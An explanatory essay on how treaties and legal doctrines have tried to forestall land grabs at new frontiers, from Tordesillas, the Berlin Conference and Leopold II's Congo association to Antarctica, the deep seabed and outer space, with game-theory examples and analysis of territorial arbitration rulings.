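# Treaties that forestalled land grabs at newly opened frontiers, and what they imply for space

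## How a newly reachable territory sets off a race

A frontier is a territory or resource that new technology has made reachable and that, in the eyes of the states competing for it, nobody yet owns. States and companies have often responded with a land grab, a race in which each claims early so that the others cannot. Occasionally, states have agreed to remove or limit the right to claim before a race had settled who owned what, which is called pre-emption. The main examples are the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the deep-seabed rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). No agreement prevented the Scramble for Africa, in which European powers partitioned most of the continent within a few decades.

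European governments treated Africa and the Americas as open for the taking, although both already had inhabitants and rulers. Antarctica, the ocean floor and the Moon had no inhabitants to dispossess.

### What opens a frontier

Disease, above all malaria, kept Europeans out of most of Africa for about four centuries. Headrick, in *Imperialism and Technology*, attributes their later entry to steamboats that could navigate shallow rivers, medical advances such as quinine, and much better firearms. By one estimate he cites, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. Headrick considers technology necessary but not sufficient to explain that expansion, since the people involved also had motives, from missionary work to personal glory. But he thinks a new power over nature strongly tempts whoever holds it.

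Aircraft let explorers survey Antarctica much faster. The Australian Hubert Wilkins made the first powered flight there in November 1928. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Celebrating 90 years of Antarctic aviation* (2018) describes a single journey on which he and his pilot surveyed ground that a dog sled would have needed months to cross. Wilkins also dropped a flag in the name of George V, according to the Byrd Polar and Climate Research Center's *The scramble for Antarctica*, and named most of the new land after Hearst, the American publisher who had paid for the trip.

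In 1958 a UN conference decided, as the American history site Bunk puts it, that a country's continental shelf ran as far and as deep as the country could drill, so its claim to the seabed could grow with its technology. Drilling improved so fast that within a decade a state could have claimed most of an ocean, and a congressman from Florida proposed that the United States occupy about two-thirds of the North Atlantic. President Lyndon Johnson (1966), in *Remarks at the Commissioning of the Research Ship Oceanographer*, warned against "a race to grab and to hold the lands under the high seas", and by then rockets had made space reachable too.

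The main dates are these:

- 1494: Spain and Portugal divide the Americas between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas.
- 1884–85: European powers meet in Berlin and agree on rules for new claims on the African coast.
- 1939: Norway claims a sector of Antarctica while a German expedition is on its way there.
- 1959: Twelve states sign the Antarctic Treaty, which enters into force in 1961.
- 1967: The Outer Space Treaty opens for signature in January and enters into force in October.
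- 1970: The UN General Assembly declares the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind.
- 1979: States begin to sign the Moon Agreement, which neither superpower supports.
- 1980: A convention creates CCAMLR, the commission that regulates fishing around Antarctica.
- 1982: States conclude UNCLOS, in force from 1994, which also governs claims to the Arctic seabed.
- 2017: Nine states and the European Union agree to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean.

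### Why states race when all would prefer restraint

Suppose two states can reach an unclaimed coast. If both wait, each gets a benefit of 5. If one claims first, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 3, because expeditions, garrisons and quarrels use up part of the coast's value.

| | B waits | B claims |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 9 |
| **A claims** | A 9, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

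If B waits, A gets 9 by claiming and 5 by waiting. If B claims, A gets 3 by claiming and 1 by waiting. Claiming is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both claim and get 3 each, when both could have had 5 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not help by itself, because a state that believes its rival's promise gains 4 by breaking its own.

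The race destroys value because the two states share 10 if both wait and 6 if both claim. Economists have studied this kind of competition, for example in *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990). When land is free to whoever arrives first, people arrive before it is worth farming and give up better uses of those years. Governments do much the same. In March 1893 The Spectator reported a speech by the British foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, who was delimiting twenty frontiers and found that the charts almost never showed the places concerned. He still favoured expansion, and said that Britain was "pegging out claims" for the future.

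The table gives two separate reasons to claim, gain (9 is more than 5) and fear (3 is more than 1). Fear alone can be enough to start a race, as Norway's case illustrates. Norwegian expeditions had surveyed a stretch of the Antarctic mainland around 1930, but the government did not want to challenge Britain, the dominant power there, and set aside the question of a claim in 1934. In December 1938 Adolf Hoel, the head of Norway's polar survey, went to Berlin to give a lecture and heard by chance about a secret German expedition to the area. According to the Norwegian Polar Institute's *Did you know that Norway snatched Dronning Maud Land* (2011), officials met in secret on 5 January 1939, and the cabinet approved the annexation on 14 January. The polar historian Harald Dag Jølle, in *Norway's path to the Antarctic Treaty*, likewise attributes the decision to fear that Germany would annex the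 land first.

However, the Norwegian government's *Norway's history in the Antarctic* names whaling as the main reason for all of Norway's Antarctic annexations. The two accounts are largely compatible, since whaling explains why Norway wanted the coast and the German ships explain why it acted that January. It is less clear what Norway stood to lose, and states can race for territory that later turns out to be worth little. Whalers had already moved to the open sea and no longer needed stations on land, and the Norwegian Polar Institute judges that a German occupation would have done little economic harm.

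So far the example assumes that each state cares only about its own total. James Clay Moltz (2009), in *Toward Cooperation or Conflict on the Moon?*, argues that states on past frontiers typically pursued relative gains, or advantages over their rivals, and that most unclaimed territories became sources of conflict as a result. If A values only its lead over B, then claiming first is worth 8, arriving late is worth minus 8, and both waiting and both racing are worth 0. A still does best by claiming, but it no longer has reason to prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so an agreement benefits the two states only if they also care about the waste from racing.

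One way to make restraint rational is to attach a penalty to claiming, for instance by having other states refuse to recognise the claim or punish the claimant elsewhere. In the example, the penalty has to exceed 4, so that a first claim yields less than the 5 from waiting. A penalty of 3 would be too small, because each state would still want to claim if it expected the other to hold back (6 against 5). It would want to hold back if it expected the other to claim (1 against 0), so each state would have a reason to bluff that it was going to claim.

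Repetition can also help. Suppose the two states play the same game every year, each refuses to cooperate again once the other has cheated, and each values next year's benefit at a fraction *d* of this year's. Waiting forever is then worth 5/(1 − *d*). Cheating now is worth 9 this year and 3 in every later year, or 9 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Waiting is at least as good when *d* is two-thirds or more, so fairly patient states can keep a bargain without outside enforcement.

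This second remedy works poorly for land, because a successful claim may leave nothing to compete for the following year and may permanently strengthen the claimant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of Russia, which grew from a regional tsardom into an empire partly through better military technology and still owes much of its power to the territory it gained. Fishing is closer to a repeated game, because the fleets return every season.

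### Three legal statuses

A frontier's legal status affects these payoffs because it determines what the first to arrive can get. Three statuses recur, and three questions can be used to tell them apart.

| | Who may own it? | Who may use it? | Who gets the income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terra nullius** | The state that acquires it by occupation | Whoever gets there, until a state owns it; then that state decides | The owner |
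| **Res communis** | No one | Everyone | Whoever extracts the resource |
| **Common heritage of mankind** | No state, company or person | All states for peaceful purposes, but miners only under joint rules | Everyone, through a system of sharing |

Terra nullius is Latin for land belonging to nobody. Marques de Azevedo (2023) defines it as territory over which no state is sovereign. Under the law, a state can acquire such territory by occupation, which usually must be effective, meaning that the state actually and continuously exercises its authority there. In the example, there is the most to gain from racing when the territory has this status.

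Res communis, a thing common to all, goes back to Roman law. *The Common Heritage of Mankind* (Arnold, 1975) lists the air, rainwater, rivers and the sea with its shores among the things Roman lawyers put beyond private rights. In modern international law the term generally covers the high seas and outer space. No state may bring them under its sovereignty, and each must avoid harming others' use of them.

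The common heritage of mankind is a much younger idea. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area* give this status to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which UNCLOS calls the Area. They vest all rights to its resources in mankind as a whole and appoint the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to act on mankind's behalf. The ISA must provide for equitable sharing of the financial benefits, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries. How much sharing the principle requires has been disputed ever since. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (2024) calls the doctrine a chimera from the outset, but also a going concern in international law.

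Badreddine (2025) objects that some writers call outer space *res communis* without separating *res communis omnium*, roughly a commons open to everyone, from *res communis humanitatis*, a common heritage belonging to humanity as a whole. A mining company would keep its profits under the first reading and might have to share them under the second. The Outer Space Treaty does not settle the matter by name, since it never uses the term *res communis*.

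### Owning the land and owning what comes out of it

Sovereignty over a place and ownership of the things taken from it are separate rights. *The Common Heritage of Mankind* (Kiss, 1985) describes the traditional position that the high seas belong to everybody, while their fish and minerals become the property of whoever exploits them. Similarly, on land, Moltz gives the example of an oil company that can hold a lease to drill in a national forest without owning the forest.

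A ban on sovereignty may not stop a race for resources. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate the Moon and other celestial bodies, but Article I leaves all states free to use them. The central dispute in space mining law is whether "use" includes extracting ice or metal and selling it. UNCLOS is clearer about the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It forbids claims of sovereignty there and bars anyone from acquiring minerals outside the International Seabed Authority's rules.

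A state can also hold resource rights without full sovereignty. UNCLOS gives every coastal state rights over the minerals of its continental shelf, as defined in Article 76, without changing the legal status of the water above. Under Article 77, those rights do not depend on occupation or on any proclamation. A coastal state that does nothing for fifty years keeps its rights, so it has no reason to hurry.

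### Five ways to respond to a race

Governments can forbid claims altogether, as they did for celestial bodies in 1967. In the two-state example, a ban works only if a state that broke it would lose more than the 4 it would gain, so the ban's success depends largely on how other states would react to a violation.

A treaty can also freeze claims, which means it neither recognises nor cancels them, and nobody can strengthen them while it lasts. The Antarctic Treaty froze the claims of seven states. Governments can accept a freeze more easily than a ban because they don't have to tell their public that they gave up national territory. A freeze also removes the incentive to keep people in a territory merely to support a claim. While the Antarctic Treaty was still being negotiated, Jølle writes, Norway kept its Antarctic station open and three men stayed for a third winter, because the government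 feared that closing it would look like a lack of interest. Some freezes have a time limit. The Arctic fishing agreement lasts at least 16 years, according to ASIL's *Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2018).

Sharing the proceeds changes the payoffs most directly. If the two states pool what they earn and split it equally, a first claimant's 9 and its rival's 1 become 5 each, so a state gains nothing by claiming first rather than waiting. But the claimant may also lose its reason to invest. Critics of the seabed regime make that complaint, and Moltz attributes the United States' absence from UNCLOS largely to the treaty's redistributive clauses.

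Dividing a territory in advance gives each party a share, but the arrangement is vulnerable to states left out of the negotiations. The Treaty of Tordesillas divided the Americas between Spain and Portugal. Moltz attributes its collapse to the spread of ships and navigation good enough for rivals to follow, the number of great powers, and the general acceptance of war. The continental shelf rule is more durable because it applies the same formula to every coastal state.

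The least ambitious approach is to regulate only how states make claims, for instance by requiring them to notify one another, as the Berlin conference did for the African coast. Such rules may prevent some clashes. But if they raise the outcome of a joint race from, say, 3 to 4 for each side, a state still does better by claiming than by waiting. It gets 9 rather than 5 if the other side waits, and 4 rather than 1 if the other side claims. The race therefore continues, though in a more orderly way.

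### Why space raises the question now

States agreed on the Outer Space Treaty before anyone had walked on the Moon. Launch has since become far cheaper, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) credits SpaceX with reviving interest in who governs space. The stakes could be very large, since by Forethought's figure the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Moltz worried in 2009 that a sudden fall in the cost of spaceflight would bring many countries to the Moon at once and put the treaty under unbearable pressure. A newer concern is that one country or company, perhaps because AI had sped up its industry, would get so far ahead that there would be no race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such a leader could come to dominate everyone else without military action and without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. It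 also argues that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if international law clearly prohibited taking space resources for exclusive use.

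## How states acquire title to unowned land

A state acquires terra nullius, or unowned land, by being the first to do what the law requires for title, a right to territory that holds good against other states. Spain and Portugal once argued that discovering a coast was enough. By the nineteenth century the usual test was effective occupation. Three rulings on disputed islands between 1928 and 1933 determined how much state authority occupation required. A fourth ruling, in 1975, addressed the prior question of what land counts as unowned.

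### Why discovery is not enough

In January 1906 the American general Leonard Wood visited Palmas, a small inhabited island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, and was surprised to find the Dutch flag flying there. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, in a treaty whose boundaries included Palmas. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, where the Swiss jurist Max Huber decided it as sole arbitrator in 1928.

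The United States relied mainly on discovery. A Spanish explorer had apparently seen the island in October 1526, and Spain had passed its rights to the United States. Huber was willing to suppose that in the 1520s merely seeing land gave sovereignty over it. But he distinguished the creation of a right from its continued existence. The law of 1526 determined what Spain had gained, but to still hold it in 1898 Spain had to satisfy the law as it had since developed, which by then required effective occupation. On a view less favorable to Spain, discovery had only ever given an inchoate title, an incomplete claim that the discoverer must perfect by occupying the place within a reasonable period, and Spain had not done so in more than 350 years.

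Huber based the requirement on a sovereign's duty to other states. A sovereign may keep them out of its territory, but in return it must protect their rights and those of their citizens there, which it cannot do without some presence.

The Dutch evidence was weak. Since 1677, the Dutch East India Company and later the Dutch state had made contracts with the princes of a larger island, who also held Palmas. A tax list showed 88 taxpayers on Palmas at one florin each, and in 1896 an official gave the headman a coat of arms. But the Dutch official who went there in November 1895 thought he was the first colonial officer to visit. Huber still awarded Palmas to the Netherlands, because he expected few acts of authority on a small, distant island and Spain had shown none. He added that the Dutch flag and coat of arms alone would have been enough, since even the beginnings of an administration outweigh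 an old discovery that nobody followed up.

### A declaration made from a ship

Clipperton is an uninhabited atoll about 1,280 kilometres off Acapulco. On 17 November 1858 a French naval lieutenant, Victor Le Coat de Kerwéguen, drew up a declaration of French sovereignty aboard a merchant ship half a mile from shore. A few of the crew got ashore with difficulty, and three days later the ship left without putting up a flag or any other marker. The lieutenant informed the French consulate in Honolulu, which told the Hawaiian government and published the declaration in a local newspaper. France then did almost nothing about Clipperton for 39 years.

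In November 1897 a French warship found three men on Clipperton Island collecting guano for a San Francisco company. They raised an American flag, but the United States said it had no claim. The next month a Mexican gunboat arrived, made the men lower that flag and put up Mexico's. According to Sellares (2021), Mexico also kept a garrison on the island and later abandoned it. In 1909 France and Mexico agreed to let the king of Italy, Victor Emmanuel III, decide who owned the island, and he ruled in January 1931.

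His award, published as *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1933), gave the island to France as of the day of the declaration. Mexico argued that it had inherited Clipperton from Spain, which had discovered it. The king found no proof of the discovery or that Spain had ever acted on it. He agreed that a state must take possession in fact and not just in name, which ordinarily means setting up an organisation on the spot that can enforce its laws. But he treated that organisation as a means of taking possession that is not always necessary. If a place has no inhabitants and nobody contests the state's control, possession is complete from the moment the state appears there. France had never meant to give up the island, so it did not lose its title through later inactivity.

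The Clipperton award is hard to reconcile with Huber's view that a state must maintain its authority as well as establish it. The editors of the German journal that printed the award evidently thought so too, because a footnote refers readers to the Palmas ruling instead of criticizing the award in detail. The two rulings are partly compatible, since Palmas had a permanent population, whose government would normally leave some trace, while Clipperton had nobody to govern. But they still conflict on what happens if a state makes a valid claim and then stays away for decades.

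### Eastern Greenland

Denmark's settlements in Greenland were nearly all on the west coast. On 10 July 1931 Norway announced that it had occupied a stretch of the east coast, which it regarded as terra nullius, and Denmark went to court within two days.

There had been a small land grab in the years before. Norwegians built a wireless station there in 1922, over Danish protests, along with many hunting cabins. In 1924 the two governments agreed on hunting and fishing rights for twenty years, each reserving its position on sovereignty. Then in 1930 Norway gave police powers to some of its citizens in the area, and Denmark responded by planning to send its own police with a three-year scientific expedition. In June 1931 Norway proposed that neither side perform any act of sovereignty while the 1924 agreement lasted. Denmark refused because it believed it already owned the coast and that accepting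 would concede the point. Norwegian hunters had by then raised a flag on the coast. The Norwegian government first called this "an entirely private act", but made it official nine days later.

In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Denmark. A title of this kind requires the intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of authority. The judges required little of the second, observing that tribunals had often been "satisfied with very little" where no other state had a better claim, especially in thinly populated country. Denmark could point to eighteenth-century trading laws worded for the whole of Greenland, a concession it had granted an Englishman on the east coast in 1863, and many treaties in which other states had let it exclude Greenland. No other state disputed its claim until 1921. The station and the cabins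 gave Norway no title, because the land already belonged to Denmark when Norway occupied it. The court also ruled against Norway on the separate ground that it had recognised Danish sovereignty in earlier agreements.

Janice Cavell, a historian at Canada's foreign ministry, notes that lawyers frequently cite the case for the principle that a state can acquire polar territory with little actual exercise of sovereignty. Later tribunals have applied the principle more generally. In the *Eritrea/Yemen* award (1998), on islands in the Red Sea, the arbitrators required a continuous and peaceful display of authority but adjusted both conditions to the nature of the territory and the size of its population. They considered evidence including patrols, fishing licences, oil concessions and lighthouses. A state therefore needs to do less to acquire title to remote territory, but more if another state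 makes a competing claim.

### What each rule does to the race

Suppose a coast will be worth 100 in twenty years, when ships can use it, and nothing before then. Suppose also that one voyage costs 5 and that a manned post costs 5 a year. (Interest is left out to keep the sums simple.)

If a declaration from a ship is enough to acquire title, as at Clipperton, the first state able to make the voyage should go at once, because it pays 5 for land worth 100. Little is wasted, but title depends on speed, so a state with a lead in ships could take every coast it can reach in a single season.

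If title requires a permanent post, a state with no rivals would wait until the coast was nearly usable. A state with a rival would rather open its post ten years early, at a cost of 50, than lose the coast, and its rival would then go eleven years early. If this continues, the winner arrives twenty years early and spends the coast's full value of 100 on being first, which is the waste economists describe in races for free land. The advantage of requiring a post is that no state can hold more than it can afford to occupy, so latecomers may still find something left.

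A rule that granted title for discovery alone would require even less of a claimant than Clipperton's rule, since a person in an aircraft can see a lot of land in a day. Huber reduced what an explorer could gain by treating discovery as an incomplete title that had to be completed within a "reasonable period", though he never said how long that was. Under his rule, a discoverer still has a head start and a reason to return quickly.

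When deciding who holds title, courts generally ignore what a state does after a dispute has begun, unless it is continuing what it did before. This discourages a last-minute rush to build, but it also gives states a reason to build before anyone objects. In the *Pedra Branca* judgment (2008), about a tiny island near Singapore, the International Court of Justice held that a state can lose territory by failing to respond when another state acts as sovereign there. Singapore won the island partly for that reason. States therefore have to watch one another and protest such acts, even over islands they hardly care about.

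### Claims based on geography

States that cannot show much activity on a territory often argue from contiguity, the idea that land belongs to the state it lies next to. The United States used this argument to claim Palmas as part of the Philippine group, but Huber rejected it. He found no settled rule supporting it, noted that the same governments had argued both for and against it at different times, and thought it too imprecise to give anything but arbitrary results. Morocco made a version of the argument for Western Sahara, saying that its long-standing rule should count for more because the territory was desert and adjoined its own. The International Court of Justice was unconvinced, and observed that if the two were so close, the scarcity of evidence of Moroccan authority was harder to explain.

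In the polar variant, called the sector principle, a state draws lines along the meridians from the two ends of its coast to the pole and claims all the land between them. Pascal Poirier, a Canadian senator, proposed this for the Arctic in 1907, and the Soviet Union claimed the islands in its sector by decree in 1926. Several Antarctic claims are similarly wedge-shaped. Sector lines avoid the vagueness Huber complained about, but his other objection still applies, since a line on a map excludes everyone else without providing any government. No international tribunal has upheld a title on this ground alone.

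When geography determines who gets a territory, as with the continental shelf, everyone knows the outcome in advance and nobody gains by arriving first. When tribunals instead require activity in the territory, states govern more on the ground but also race to get there. However, a geographical rule gives nothing to distant states, so they have little reason to accept it.

### Land that was not empty

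Unlike Clipperton, Palmas and Greenland were inhabited, but neither ruling gave the inhabitants a say in who was sovereign. Huber held that contracts with native rulers were not treaties under international law, though they could be evidence of a colonial power's authority. The Greenland judges held that Inuit could not have ended Norwegian sovereignty by destroying the medieval Norse settlements, because conquest requires a war between two states.

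The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara was terra nullius when Spain colonised it, from 1884. The judges unanimously answered that it was not, according to the court's French summary, *Sahara occidental* (1975). In *Western Sahara* (1975), they found that states at the time did not regard land as terra nullius if its people had a social and political organisation. States acquired such land by agreement with local rulers. The people of Western Sahara were mostly nomads who followed the rains, but they had chiefs, assemblies and customary law, and a tribe that opened a permanent water-hole owned it. Spain had relied on agreements with the chiefs.

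The opinion is narrower than its reputation. Mabo Native Title's page on it describes it as widely taken to be an authoritative rejection of the idea that Indigenous land could be legally empty. The court was describing what states did in the 1880s. Even if land was not legally empty, a government that wanted it could get the chiefs to sign an agreement, and the court declined to say whether those agreements were lawful or what they were worth.

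Britain mostly acquired land in Australia without making agreements with the people who lived there. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, decided in June 1992, Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people claimed their land on the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, which Queensland had annexed in 1879 without the islanders' consent. The High Court of Australia held by six to one that their title had survived annexation, and refused to keep treating the land as if nobody had owned it. The court recognised the Meriam people's property rights but did not question British sovereignty, because it thought a domestic court had no power to do so.

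The term *terra nullius* is newer than many people assume. In *The Genealogy of Terra Nullius* (2007), the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice argued that nobody used it to justify settling Australia in 1788. He argued that jurists began to write of *territorium nullius* in the 1880s, in debates about Africa, and that *terra nullius* became common in the early twentieth century, largely in connection with the polar regions. The rulings fit this account fairly well, since the Clipperton award uses *territorium nullius* and the Greenland judgment uses *terra nullius*. Fitzmaurice thought colonisers had still relied on the idea before the term existed. Europeans had argued for centuries from the Roman rule that a thing without an owner goes to its first taker, and some of them used the same rule to argue against colonisation, because the land already had owners.

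### Would an unmanned station count?

No tribunal has decided whether installing a permanent automatic weather station on an uninhabited island that no treaty covers gives a state title to the island, but the rulings suggest an answer. The question does not arise in this form on the Moon, because the Outer Space Treaty bans appropriation.

The station alone would prove little, since it could belong to a company or a university. The guano collectors who raised the American flag on Clipperton gained no title for the United States, because the government had not authorised them and did not want the island. A state that set up a station would also have to claim the island it stood on publicly or pass laws for it. The state would then have done more than France did at Clipperton in 1858, so by the reasoning in that case its title would be complete before the station took its first reading.

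Under Huber's approach the result is less certain, because a weather station protects nobody's rights and cannot enforce a law. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, ruling on two islands off Borneo, said that lighthouses do not normally count as a display of state authority. It gave Malaysia's lighthouses some weight because the islands were so small. While the island stayed empty and no other state objected, a station with an occasional inspection visit would probably be enough. If foreign miners landed, the state would have to regulate them or send somebody who could.

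Size is the bigger difficulty. A state might hold an atoll with one station, because an atoll is a single, clearly bounded place, but it could hardly hold a continent that way. Denmark did obtain all of Greenland from settlements on part of the coast, but it had laws covering the whole island and no rival for two centuries. If two states each put a station on a large empty territory, each could probably claim only the area around its own, and both would have a reason to build more as fast as they could.

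## The Scramble for Africa and Leopold II's international association

People lived in and governed nearly all of Africa before the Scramble. When European governments called a stretch of it unclaimed, they meant that no other European government had claimed it, and their own dealings show they knew that Africans governed it. Between 1854 and 1877, Britain made treaties with chiefs on the Congo River to secure free trade in their dominions. In February 1884, it signed a treaty with Portugal that recognised Portuguese sovereignty over the river's mouth. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had consulted the chiefs, and a minister replied that it had not.

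Until the 1870s Europeans in Africa mostly kept to the coasts. By the usual estimate they ruled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths in 1914. The legal historian van der Linden (2017) writes in *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)* that Europeans divided up most of the land in roughly the ten years after 1880, and that by 1914 only Liberia and Ethiopia remained independent.

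In the mid-1880s the European powers agreed to keep the Congo basin open to the trade of all nations. Most of the basin came under a body that called itself an international association but turned out to be the private venture of Leopold II, king of the Belgians.

### How an exploration society became a state

In 1876 Leopold invited geographers and explorers to a conference in Brussels. Its stated purpose was to coordinate exploration and help suppress the slave trade. The delegates founded the International African Association to build scientific stations in equatorial Africa. The association had an international committee, headed by Leopold, and national committees in the participating countries, though Britain declined to form one. It met only once, in June 1877, and never achieved its founders' aims.

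Leopold then worked through bodies that he controlled more closely. In 1878 he set up the Comité d'études du Haut Congo, a syndicate of private subscribers who wanted to trade on the upper river. One of the largest subscribers, a Dutch trading company, went bankrupt the same year and the syndicate formally dissolved, but Leopold continued the project and paid most of the cost. In 1882 he renamed it the International Association of the Congo, which was easily confused with the older International African Association. According to Hansard, a British minister told the House of Lords in April 1884 that the king was promoting the "International African Association" as a private individual and on philanthropic grounds, when the body was actually the Congo association.

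Leopold's agents, mainly the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, had meanwhile been collecting treaties from African rulers. Stanley later wrote that over 450 chiefs had freely transferred their sovereignty and their land. That is doubtful, and his biographer Tim Jeal has argued that Stanley's own treaties did not even purport to transfer sovereignty. The treaties' effect on trade is clearer. Swanepoel (2025), in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884*, quotes Sir Thomas Lister, a senior Foreign Office official who read some of them that month and thought the wording conveyed "the idea of strict monopoly". In May 1884, according to Hansard, a minister confirmed to the Commons that treaties with chiefs in the Congo valley shut out all traders except the Association's own.

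By then the Association had its first diplomatic success. In November 1883 Leopold had sent Henry Shelton Sanford, a former American minister in Brussels, to Washington. Colenbrander (1989), in *Commerce, Race, and Diplomacy*, calls Sanford a Gilded Age businessman and private diplomat. On 22 April 1884 the United States recognised the Association's flag as that of a friendly government, in return for a promise of free trade. Swanepoel thinks Leopold never meant to keep the promise, since his agents were signing exclusive contracts at the time.

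France recognised the flag the next day, in exchange for a right of first refusal if the Association ever had to sell its territory. The French expected the Association to run out of money soon. But the bargain gave every other power a reason to support Leopold's Association, because if it failed, France would take over the basin and impose French tariffs, which Britain, Germany and Portugal all feared.

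British officials distrusted the association. Lister complained in July about "an irresponsible Association of no nationality which cheats the natives out of their lands". His colleagues noted that nobody knew its constitution and that its government probably existed only on paper. But the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had decided to recognise it and pressed Britain to do the same. The British ambassador warned that a refusal would turn Germany against Britain on more important matters. Britain gave way on 16 December 1884, a month into an international conference on the region in Berlin. Most of the other states at the conference had also recognised the association by the end of February.

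In February 1885 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, learned that the Association's agents had flogged Hausa workers from the Gold Coast, who were British subjects, and that one had died after 600 lashes. He nevertheless allowed Leopold to hire replacements in Sierra Leone that April.

The Association had no seat at the conference, but it settled its borders with France and Portugal in side agreements and joined the final treaty. Later in 1885 it became the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its sovereign. Leopold wrote to the American president to announce his new title, and began by recalling that the United States had recognised the Association's flag. The US State Department's Office of the Historian has published the letter.

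### From free trade to forced labour

Under the Berlin treaty, the Free State could not tax imports for at least twenty years or grant anyone a trading monopoly. It soon ran short of money. In 1889 Leopold called another conference in Brussels, officially about the slave trade, where he got permission to charge import duties of 10 percent. He also borrowed 25 million francs from Belgium in 1890 and 7 million more in 1895, and ran a lottery.

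In September 1891 the state declared that it owned all "vacant" land, along with the ivory and rubber. Traders who bought rubber from the people who had gathered it could then be charged with possessing stolen goods. The state leased much of the land to concession companies. In place of taxes, it made Africans work a set number of hours each week, carrying loads, paddling boats or collecting rubber, and its agents enforced this with notorious brutality. In *Hearts of Darkness*, McLynn reports estimates of five to twenty million deaths, but says the figures are disputed because nobody kept a proper census.

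The legal scholar Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, argues that the free-trade rules, as well as Leopold's greed, helped to produce this outcome. On this account, trade with the interior needed a railway around the rapids on the lower Congo, and investors would not pay for one without police, courts and a government to protect it. That government needed revenue, and because the treaty had ruled out the usual source, customs duties, the state took what it needed from the land and its people.

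The argument is persuasive about the state's finances, but it probably understates Leopold's responsibility. His agents were signing exclusive treaties before the Berlin conference met, so he wanted a monopoly before any tariff rule left him short of money, though the rules may have made the extraction harsher.

In 1904 the British government published a report by its consul, Roger Casement, on how the Free State treated Africans, and a campaign for reform grew in Britain. The Free State appointed a commission of inquiry. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908. Leopold had promised to leave Belgium the territory in return for a loan, but Belgium still paid him substantial sums when it took over.

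### Telling a trust from a cover

A government deciding whether to recognise an international body can ask who appoints the people in charge, who is paid and with whose money, who audits the accounts, and who can dissolve the body or sell what it holds. If the answer each time is the same person or state, the body is international only in name.

The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* (1885), the treaty signed at the end of the conference, included an alternative to Leopold's association on the Congo. Articles 17 to 23 provided for an international commission to run navigation on the river.

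| | Leopold's Association | The navigation commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints?** | Leopold | Each signatory state, which may send one delegate |
| **Who is paid, and from what?** | Leopold's agents, mostly from his money; he stands to keep the profits | Delegates by their own governments; staff from river dues |
| **Who audits?** | Nobody outside it | The member governments, which receive yearly returns on staff and pay and must approve the tariffs |
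| **Who can dissolve or sell it?** | Leopold | The signatories jointly, by amending the treaty |

The last question was the easiest to answer at the time. A trustee who holds land for all nations cannot offer one of them first refusal on it, and London knew about the French bargain within a day or so. The governments could therefore have worked out that the Association was not a genuine trustee ten months before they signed the Berlin treaty, and some officials did. The governments recognised it anyway, because each preferred a weak Association on the Congo to a strong rival. Governments can use a test of this kind to detect a false trustee, but they may still find it useful to accept one.

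The 1876 society would have done better on the first question because it had national committees in several countries. By 1882, little of that society remained except part of its name. The questions are therefore worth asking again whenever such a body changes its name or charter.

The navigation commission satisfies every criterion in the table, but it never met. It was to be formed once five states had appointed delegates, which did not happen. Its role in supervising the free-trade rules had also shrunk, because Article 8 limited that role to parts of the basin where no power exercised sovereignty, and the powers had left almost no such places by recognising the Free State.

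Leopold's lawyers, the Belgian jurists Ernest Nys and Égide Arntz, also argued against outside supervision. They took a generous view of African rights for the time, holding that chiefs were sovereigns who could give their sovereignty away. They argued that the Free State had received its sovereignty from these chiefs and owed none of it to the governments at Berlin. They concluded that those governments could not change the Free State's obligations afterwards.

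### What the Berlin Act required

Fourteen states took part in the conference, which lasted from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. None was African, although the main European states accepted that Zanzibar was fully sovereign. Bismarck and the French government had called the conference after Britain's treaty with Portugal, which threatened to put the mouth of the Congo under Portuguese customs officers.

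Most of the General Act's 38 articles concern trade and shipping. They created a free-trade zone across the middle of Africa, from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean, where ships and merchants of every nation were to have equal access. Article 5 forbade any power with sovereign rights there from granting a monopoly. Article 6 required those powers to look after the "moral and material well-being" of the inhabitants and help suppress slavery.

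Only two articles dealt with new claims. Article 34 required a state that took possession of land on the African coast, or declared a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Article 35 required a mild version of effective occupation, in which states had to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade.

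The two articles left large gaps. They covered only the coast, most of which Europeans had already taken. Britain also kept protectorates out of Article 35. A protectorate was supposed to leave local rulers their own country while the protecting state handled foreign relations, but European states came to treat protectorates much like territory they owned. So a state could acquire a coast by getting a ruler's mark on a treaty and sending a letter to the other signatories of the Berlin Act. The American delegate John Kasson proposed that a valid claim should also require the voluntary consent of the people living there, but the other delegates did not adopt this.

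### Why rules for claiming did not stop claiming

States gave notice under Article 34 after making a claim, so rivals learned of it too late to claim the territory first. Notice might prevent two states from unknowingly claiming the same bay, but it did not reduce their incentive to claim it. The requirement to establish authority should have slowed states down, since governing costs money. The exception for protectorates mattered most here, because states could declare a protectorate over a place they could not yet afford to govern.

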